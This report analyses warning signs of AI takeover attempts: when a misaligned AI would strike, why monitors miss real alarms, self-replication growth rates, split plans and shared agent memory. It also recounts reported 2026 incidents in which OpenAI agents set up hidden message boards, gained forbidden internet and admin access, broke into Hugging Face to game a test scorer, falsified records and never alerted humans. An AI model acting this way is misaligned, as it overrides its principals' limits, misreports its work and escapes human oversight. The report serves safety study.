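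The example assumes that the AI knows these odds, that it cares only about whether it eventually wins, and that failure and replacement count as equal losses. The last assumption is important. Bostrom suggested that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its developers to give the next system a similar goal. Suppose that half of the possible replacements would share the AI's goal and have the same 40 per cent chance of achieving it. A 90 per cent chance of replacement would then reduce the goal's chance of success only as much as a 45 per cent chance did before. Waiting would give the goal a 22 per cent chance of success, and the AI would stay quiet. Similar models therefore make a warning less likely even if they never communicate.

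Better security can also lead an AI to delay a takeover attempt. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of success now and would have a 40 per cent chance next year, but is 90 per cent likely to be replaced before then. Waiting gives it only a 4 per cent chance overall, so it would act now. If better security cut its present chance to 3 per cent but left next year's at 40, it would wait. People would be safer this year but would lose the warning that a failed attempt would give, so they would have to use the extra year to reduce the AI's later chance of success as well.

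Saklakov reaches a more aggressive conclusion from different assumptions. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward *r* at every time step and values each step at 99 per cent of the one before. If it cooperates, it faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step:

value of cooperating = r / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50r

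value of confronting humans = 0.99r / (1 − 0.99) − C = 99r − C

Here *C* is what the AI loses by confronting people. The AI does better to confront them at once unless *C* is more than about 49*r*, so even a small risk of shutdown can be enough to provoke a confrontation. But Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant shutdown, the AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success even if *C* were zero. A weak system would then do better to cooperate, and people would get no early warning from it.

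*Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post written before the incidents of summer 2026, argues that frequent retraining and replacement of models make partial or clumsy takeover attempts more likely than the early writers on AI risk supposed, except when a model is confident it can pass its values on to its successors. People can observe how often companies replace their models. A model might also have better options than a takeover. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* thinks AI systems of roughly human ability would more likely admit that their values differ from other people's and pursue their goals without violence. Such systems would be easy to notice because they would not be hiding.

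### Real alarms among false ones

When a sign does appear, somebody has to pick it out from a great many harmless oddities. Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI sessions and one of them contains a real attempt to escape control. Its monitor is good by ordinary standards, catching 90 per cent of real attempts and wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of harmless sessions. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones:

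share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09 per cent

That is about one alarm in 1,100. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 21 working days. An employee who dismissed a randomly chosen alarm would almost certainly be right, so a reasonable person could dismiss the one that mattered. In 2026, people saw some alerts and failed to act on them.

Follow-up checks help a lot if they are independent. If a second check with the same error rates examines every flagged session, about ten false alarms and 81 per cent of real attempts remain, and the share of alarms that are real rises to about 7.5 per cent. A third check raises it to about 88 per cent. But the three checks together catch only 73 per cent of real attempts, because an attempt has to trigger all of them. Investigators can catch more by combining the evidence from every check instead of automatically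 clearing a session after one clean result.

Checks are independent only if they can fail for different reasons. Two monitors that read the same activity log will both miss whatever the log leaves out. It would be better to check the agent's written reasoning, network traffic and cloud bill, since an agent that wrote a misleading explanation would still have to send data and pay for computing.

Coordination can make the signal stronger. If 100 of the 100,000 sessions belonged to one attempt, about 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms from the same monitor would be real, or 8 per cent. The real ones might also share a feature, such as contact with the same outside server, that would help an investigator group them.

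All these figures depend on an assumed 90 per cent catch rate for the monitor. Developers usually have to measure that rate on staged attempts, and a system that recognises the staging may behave differently in a real attempt.

### The wrong explanation

People can notice an event, agree that it was serious and still misunderstand it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that every warning sign from a weak system comes with an excuse to dismiss it. The model tried to escape only in a contrived laboratory scenario, or only a small fraction of the time, or it was just playing a role. Each excuse may be true, but they argue that people will be used to hearing about escape attempts by the time a more competent system makes one.

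Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the danger had been bad people all along, and that they needed to build a stronger AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the spacecraft. In their view, AI developers can't trace the cause of a model's misbehaviour, and mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Societies might also fail to act on clear warnings.

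A capable AI system could encourage people to misread a warning sign. Bostrom imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures its engineers. They shut it down, examine what went wrong and believe they have learned something valuable, so they put more trust in the next system, which has much the same goal. Gibbs reported from Christiano's lectures that if a government tried to shut down AI systems, they could recruit human allies and spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI. Even if there were clear signs in a company's records, the public could then argue about whom to believe, which would further delay the response.

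### Harm without visible hostile intent

Many monitors look for signs of deception or hostility, such as an agent writing that it must hide something, but some harmful plans contain no such signs. Bostrom describes an AI that never wishes its project's sponsor ill and whose goal is to make the sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

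In a more ordinary case, a company might ask an AI agent to make sure its website never goes down. The agent starts spare copies of itself with three cloud providers, signs long electricity contracts and gives every copy the power to restart the others. It explains each step honestly. At the end nobody can switch the system off, and a monitor that checked its reasoning for malice would have found only a careful effort to keep the website running. People have driven plant species to extinction in a similar way, by building on the land where they grew without considering the effect on the plants.

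Some researchers doubt that an AI system could gain great power so innocently, because people would object to many of the steps. To avoid those objections, the system would have to consider what people might notice, and a monitor could look for that reasoning. People could also ask the system directly whether they would be happy with the outcome. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model's answer reflects what it has worked out, and people need to know what to ask. If someone asked the website agent whether its plan was reliable, it might honestly answer yes, and only a question about the off switch would expose the problem.

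Training might even remove the sign that monitors look for. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) cites, second-hand, a finding by the research organisation FAR AI that training a model to cheat for a higher score can stop it from representing its cheating internally as deception. If this also happens in the most capable models, a tool that searches their inner workings for deception could miss cheating that a person watching the results would recognise at once.

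People can watch what a system accumulates without having to judge its intent. A company can limit the number of copies, their spending and their permissions, and regularly test whether the off switch still works. These limits would stop both the website agent and an AI that was deliberately scheming. But legitimate projects also need more copies and money, so limits strict enough to catch the website agent early would also produce false alarms.

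## How speed, divided work and shared memory could outpace human monitoring

Limits on AI agents' copies, money and permissions help only if people enforce them while there are still few agents. The agents might multiply while people are still working out what has happened. They might also divide a plan so that nobody watching sees all of it, and share what they learn so that losing one agent does the group little harm. But agents working in a large group also have more ways to get caught.

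### Growth during the response delay

A group of copies that doubles every *d* days will double *L/d* times during a response delay of *L* days. Its size therefore multiplies by

G = 2^(L/d)

For a delay of 12 days, the doubling time makes an enormous difference:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 days | Removal rate needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,096-fold | 69% a day |
| 3 days | 16-fold | 23% a day |
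| 7 days | 3.3-fold | 10% a day |
| 30 days | 1.3-fold | 2.3% a day |

The last column is calculated from the growth rate. A group that doubles every *d* days grows at a continuous rate of ln 2/*d*, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If people remove copies at a rate *m*, the number of copies *N* changes at the rate (ln 2/*d* − *m*) × *N*. Containment requires the group to shrink, which happens only if *m* is greater than ln 2/*d*.

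People have to keep up that rate of removal. If they deleted 90 per cent of a group that doubles weekly and then stopped, the group would be back to its old size in about 23 days.

The same formula gives the time people have to respond. Suppose an attempt starts with ten copies, and ordinary shutdown can handle up to 10,000. That is about ten doublings, so people have ten weeks if the copies double weekly and ten days if they double daily. A tenfold increase in shutdown capacity would add only about 3.3 doublings. When copies multiply quickly, it is usually better to shorten the delay than to prepare to shut down more copies.

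The delay is hard to shorten when people are the slow part. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technological progress has the same effect as slowing everything that doesn't speed up with it, including human thought and institutions with fixed schedules. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the doubling time fell from a week to about 17 hours and the delay stayed at 12 days, growth during the delay would rise from 3.3-fold to about 145,000-fold.

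People don't necessarily lose when AI speeds up. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards can still have an adequate margin while the gap between AI capabilities and human control is widening. For example, a 16-fold increase from three copies produces only 48.

### How fast could AI systems copy themselves?

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. As in the containment condition, growth depends on how fast the agents gain resources and how fast people remove the agents. At the time, leading models could not complete every step of copying themselves, so their population effectively could not double.

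*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent was told to break into a web server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy running. In one run, a freely downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

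Each copy generally took 30 to 60 minutes. When agents using Qwen3.6-27B agreed to try, they produced a working copy in 33 per cent of attempts against a single server. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, though it was copying a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what the best systems can do now.

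A chain of three copies suggests a lower limit on the doubling time but doesn't measure it. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts worked, the group would double about every 2.4 hours. If every attempt worked, it would double every hour. Growth would stop when the group ran out of suitable machines. A group doubling every 2.4 hours would fill 10,000 of them in about 32 hours.

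The number of machines within reach matters at least as much as the copying time. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A target needs powerful graphics chips and enough disk space, and few servers exposed to the internet have them. In the tests, the researchers gave the agent the target's address. Each target had one easy flaw, lacked the layers of defence a real company might use, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

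Agents could also rent machines, but then money would limit their growth. The smaller models in the test ran on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy would pay $36 a day for its machine. Suppose it earns $46 a day and needs $250 to set up another copy (both figures are invented). If the copies pool their surplus, their number would double about every 17 days. A copy that earned only $30 a day would stop running when its savings ran out.

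A third route is to use someone else's access to a commercial AI service. A new agent then needs only instructions and a working access key, so it could start almost at once without moving a model. But the provider can cancel the key and has records of what the agent did with it.

Failed attempts lengthen the doubling time but may not stop the growth. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, in an isolated virtual network. Although individual attacks were fragile, the worm as a whole was resilient because surviving copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked.

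Earlier evidence was more mixed. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication with conflicting results, and neither showed an agent sustaining replication through realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection. Air and colleagues have since combined hacking and copying in one process. They did not test whether the agents could find targets for themselves, pay for machines or survive a determined effort to remove them.

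An agent also has to try to copy itself. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. An ordinary assignment might still give an agent a reason to do it. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which agents must keep a service's workload balanced, and another in which an automatic process keeps shutting down what they deploy.

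These findings make a doubling time of hours plausible while easy targets last, and one of weeks more plausible once copies have to cover their own costs. The fictional *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* falls between the two. In it, rogue AI systems appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 copies by November, which would mean doubling roughly every eight days if they began with one. Even the slower rates would be a problem for companies that take a long time to notice an intruder. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days.

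### When a larger group grows faster

The growth formula assumes that each copy makes new copies equally well in a small group or a large one. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) replace that assumption with the Allee effect from ecology, in which animals do better in larger groups. For instance, researchers in 1932 found that goldfish survived longer together than alone. If the effect is strong, a small population dies out in conditions where a large one would grow.

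In their model, agents work together on attempts to gain machines. Over the time one attempt takes, the group loses a fraction μ of its members to shutdowns, expired access and so on. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one, and the chance of success *p(N)* rises with the size of the group:

change in the group = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

The group grows only if *p(N)* is greater than μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on how many there were, so a group of a thousand weak agents would shrink just as a group of ten would. Collaboration creates a critical size above which the group grows, even if no individual agent becomes more capable.

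In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs 20 per cent to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the group shrink, but a group of more than about 463 would grow.

The critical size depends heavily on what defenders do. In the same example, if they raised the loss rate by a quarter, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Better models would lower it, to about 240 if the 16 agents succeeded 12 per cent of the time instead of 10.

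Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and they don't know whether any real group of agents is near such a threshold. The model also leaves out some limits on growth, since it assumes that machines never become scarce and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Whatever the exact numbers, the practical warning is that findings about small groups of agents may not apply to much larger ones. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16.

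### A plan in pieces

In compartmentalised work, each agent, and each person watching it, sees only one part of the whole. Companies organise work this way for good reasons, such as privacy and specialisation, but every overseer can then do a careful job and still miss a harmful plan.

Suppose every harmful project has the same five parts, all of them ordinary business, such as renting a server or hiring a contractor. Each part also appears, independently of the others, in one harmless project in ten, and only one project in 100,000 is harmful. If five overseers each see a different part, each should put the chance of harm at about 1 in 10,000 and would be right to let the work continue. Someone who saw all five parts would put it at about 50 per cent, but none of the overseers has that combined evidence.

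The 50 per cent figure is too high if the parts tend to occur together in harmless projects, as they often would. A growing company, for example, may rent servers and hire contractors in the same month. Looking at all the parts together would therefore still produce some false alarms, though far fewer than investigating every rented server.

The danger can also come from combining different models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a person can combine two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither reliably completes alone. Testing each model separately would not show what the pair could do.

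The best-known human example of compartmentalised work is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), the project helped establish compartmentalisation as a method of government secrecy. Its security officers still investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people. Most of these leaks appear to have been accidental.

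A fragment of the secret revealed little by itself. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235. Investigators, who knew what the material was for, traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Few listeners could have worked out from this that their government was building a bomb.

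Compartments worked much less well against an opponent who was collecting the pieces. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that the Soviet Union learned pretty much everything about the bomb. People watching AI agents would also need to collect the pieces. They have the advantage that they can lawfully inspect many of the records, but an AI company, a cloud provider and a bank may each hold a different piece, and all three have legal and commercial reasons not to share it.

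### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Agents can also lose sight of the overall task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether AI models that behave well alone also behave well in teams. They gave five of Anthropic's Claude models tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and a missed case was fatal, so the agents had to decide how many deaths to risk to save money.

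In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a project manager split it among eight programmers, who shared a workspace but could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

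More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task therefore did not reliably predict a good result on another.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. They had another Claude model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested less often, found harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. Some agents ignored the problem or explained it away because it was outside their assignment.

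On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for most of the gap. Averaged across models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. When the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, discovering and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points. But on the news recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

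Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the more capable models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety document for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. An independent ethics lead also helped when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

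The agents in this study were not plotting anything, and all the models came from one company. But the results weaken the hope that if some agents were working toward a harmful goal, others would notice and raise the alarm. Agents that stay within their own assignments will often not look at what others are doing. A safety lead would make discovery more likely, but that agent needs wide access, so people would have to watch it especially closely.

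### What a common store adds

Many AI agents work for a limited time and begin the next job without remembering the last. Shared memory, such as a folder of cloud files they can all open, lets one agent continue another's work. In the example of the forty stray copies, one copy might spend six hours looking for neglected accounts, write down what it found and stop. Another could read the notes and carry on. The project could continue for as long as the notes were available, even if no agent ran for more than a day.

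A common store also prevents duplicated work. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts to check and each check takes an hour. Forty copies with a shared list would finish in 25 hours. If each copy picked accounts at random without a list, the group would have checked only about 63 per cent of them by then. If one copy found something useful, the other 39 could use it immediately. Crawley and Tanaka estimate that pooling separate work makes a group's useful output grow in proportion to its size, while reusing one another's discoveries could make it grow roughly with the square of its size. They also note that communication can become a bottleneck. A folder with ten thousand contributors would presumably also contain many useless entries.

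The same folder can undo the advantage of dividing the work. Five overseers who each saw a harmless fragment would learn far more from the folder where the agents combine the fragments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a similar store, a message board inside OpenAI's systems where they shared discoveries. A person who finds such a store can read the plan, identify the agents that use it and cut off their access. An agent that confessed could hand over the other agents' notes as well as its own.

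People who find a store have to decide whether to close it immediately or watch it for a while. Watching may reveal copies they would otherwise miss, but it delays the response further. Over two days of watching, the number of copies grows by about 22 per cent if they double weekly and quadruples if they double daily.

The agents could give every copy its own notes instead of relying on one shared store. In Air and colleagues' test, each new copy carried the model, the software and the original instructions, so people would have had to disable every copy to stop them. But separate notes soon go out of date, and updating them requires messages that people might notice.

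Shared memory in model weights would be much harder to inspect than a file, because nobody could read it as text. If a company trained its next model on records of what its agents had done, useful lessons could pass to every copy of that model. But this is a slow way to share a discovery, and it depends on the company doing the training.

### Would one of the agents talk?

Large human conspiracies are hard to keep secret because any member might confess or make a mistake. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a model. For a group of constant size, and when leaks are rare, it is approximately

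chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−pNt)

Here *p* is the chance that a given member exposes the secret in a year, *N* is the number of members and *t* is the time in years. Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million.

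The original paper misapplied its formula to groups whose size changes. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, and did not change the results for groups of constant size. A reader commenting at PLOS ONE (2016), which published the paper, replied that if a major error doesn't change a conclusion, people should question the method. The correction is important for AI agents because their number may grow quickly. In a group that keeps doubling, about half of the agents' total working time falls within the latest doubling period. Most opportunities for a leak therefore come late, when the group is already near its largest.

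If 1,200 agents worked together for 12 days, the total would be 14,400 agent-days, or about 39 agent-years. Even at Grimes's highest leak rate for humans, the chance of a leak would be only about 1 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would require about one report per 21,000 agent-days, roughly 70 times the highest human rate. The argument that "someone would have talked" is much more convincing for a plot that lasts decades than for one that lasts 12 days.

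However, a daily rate may understate the chance of a leak. An agent that does a month's work in a day may also have a month's worth of chances to object or make a mistake. Multiplying the highest human rate by 30 would raise the chance of a leak to about 25 per cent.

The human rates are doubtful. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, since nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. That would make the estimates of *p* too high. But Grimes also counted all 30,000 National Security Agency employees as members of the PRISM conspiracy. If only 300 had known enough to expose it, the estimate for each of them would be about 100 times higher. Because the human figures could be far off in either direction, they are a very rough guide to AI agents.

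### Do copies leak independently?

Direct tests suggest that some AI agents report wrongdoing far more readily than people do. In an experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside another agent that cheated. The two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, while the other models did so in 0 to 20 per cent. Telling agents to expect an auditor raised the overall rate only from 29 to 31 per cent.

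These large differences between models mean that a larger group of AIs would not necessarily be more likely to produce a report. If a model never reports, ten thousand copies of it would produce no reports. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, treats leaks as independent events, but copies of one model share their training and may all fail to report. A group that mixed models from several developers would be more likely to include one that reports.

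Training can also change how readily agents report concerns. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes tests at different stages of training that rewarded agents for their collective results. In one scenario, groups of eight agents could take control from a human committee. None did so in any of 300 runs, although most agents considered it. Early in training, at least one agent in every group reported a concern to an independent inspector. Later, at most 7 per cent of groups reported to the inspector or appealed to the committee.

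Agents that refuse to join a harmful plan don't necessarily expose it. In another scenario, at least 99 per cent of the agents refused to sign a doctored safety report throughout training, but the share that also told the regulator fell from 68 per cent to about 37 per cent before recovering to 68 per cent.

A force of 1,200 agents contains 150 groups of eight. If the groups acted independently, even the low rate of 7 per cent per group would make at least one report almost certain, and a rate of 1 per cent would still give a 78 per cent chance of one. But the tested agents had an inspector to write to, and their situation was simulated. In a real plot, the agents might have nobody obvious to tell, or might all find the same reason to keep quiet.

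Someone also has to take the report seriously. Between 1992 and 1997 Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI's crime laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the lab's unreliable forensic work. They ignored him, and the scandal became public only about six years after his first warnings.

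## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. None of these signs was a report from an agent. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have since published dated accounts, so readers can follow, at times hour by hour, what people could have known and what they did about it.

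### The first notes and the first warnings

On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a file it could not get. It could write to Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI's agents used to install software, so it left a note there asking other agents to upload the file. According to OpenAI's August technical report, other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but they could now communicate through these notes.

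By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the open internet, partly with information from the board. At about the same time, and within about two weeks of the first note, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the next emergency did not know what that team had seen, or did not realise that it mattered.

The second warning came a month later. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The responders understood fairly well what was happening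 and could have ended the run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not necessary.

One plausible reason is that responders expect to see hacking during a hacking test, so a network scan that would cause alarm in a payroll department looks like ordinary work. OpenAI has since reversed its default for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

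The break-in came from tests that OpenAI started in July, so stopping the June run would not have prevented it by itself. But a proper investigation on 27 June would have given the company two weeks to find out why its agents kept talking to one another.

### A shutdown that did not last

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. The next day responders found an administrator account that agents had created for themselves. The responders took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a fresh copy running by the early hours of 6 July. This erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

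This emergency repair was quick, but it failed because the people in charge had not understood the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. One group of employees had already seen the board in May, and another had described it on 27 June. The leaders closed the security holes they knew about and let similar agents start again.

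An agent reached the open internet just after midnight on 8 July, and agents had a new message board by that afternoon. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. Wiping Artifactory had removed the old notes but not what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, which probably made a message board more obvious to them.

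The containment of 5 July therefore lasted about three days, of which the agents spent at least one switched off.

### The break-in and its discovery

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board within three hours of the first one. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one every ten seconds would have needed about 24 eight-hour days to read them all.

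Many of these agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they saw Hugging Face as a possible source of clues. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get private information out of Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon another agent ran commands on them.

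About 700 agents joined the attack. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They did this noisily, and most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted over the whole attack failed (Fortune, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the break-in from several signals that together pointed to one. Its monitoring system uses AI to separate real signals from the daily noise in security records. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the hostile actions spanned about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and the last came after the security team had cut network access. The most serious activity fell on a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of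 the week, which suggests that this was not the case before.

Most of the attack, however, ended without human action. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed the runs. A day and a half later, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. If the others had not happened to stop, its staff would probably have faced hundreds of agents on Monday.

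Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then, the company had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were or which model they ran on. Its staff used AI to reconstruct the events in hours instead of the usual days. They lost some time at the start because the commercial models they tried first refused to help, as the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The staff then switched to a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

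OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had touched its data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Agents in later test runs were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research network, and one of those runs had triggered the alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's stores. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

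On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The two companies had been investigating the same agents separately. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected the break-in six days before that alert.

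Shutting everything down took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work that used that family of research models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model most responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI needed ten days to find every version, even though it owned the models and the computers they ran on.

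If the forbidden internet access of 26 May was the first harmful act, responders took 54 days to begin stopping the runs. Nearly all of that time was spent identifying the cause and deciding to act. Noticing the problem took almost no time and acting took a few hours, so better alarms alone would have shortened the delay very little.

### Seven hundred agents and no report to a human

The agents often knew they were doing something wrong. METR found many that described the attack in their written reasoning as outside the scope of their task. One continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI, some other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, another vetoed the plan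 as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work for any agent that considered alerting people, and found between three and six. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others could see no user to report to and did not look for another route. One agent posted a request for urgent containment on the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

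Objections made only to other agents were easy to overcome. One agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's servers might do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

These results count against the expectation that large groups of agents will leak, but they are weaker evidence about agents in general than 700 independent decisions would be. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, so they were unlikely to have decided independently. OpenAI had also not given them an obvious person to tell. In the Avalon-M1 tests, where agents could write to an inspector, some did.

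The agents left a great deal of evidence. They rarely tried to hide anything from humans, and they wrote down their plans in plain, excitable language. Some falsified parts of their own records to fool the automatic scorer, but METR found only small trials of this. OpenAI already used monitors to read its agents' reasoning during most of its internal coding work, but it had not switched them on for these tests.

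OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, and it is much easier to build a detector for an attack that has already happened. People would still have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June an alert sent to people did not stop a run.

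OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, so the account of who inside the company saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

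The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. The records were too long for them to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and METR cannot rule out that the agents lied. The investigators needed AI to work out what had happened even though the attack was over and OpenAI was cooperating.

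### An hour's response at the AI Security Institute

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had been attacking outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

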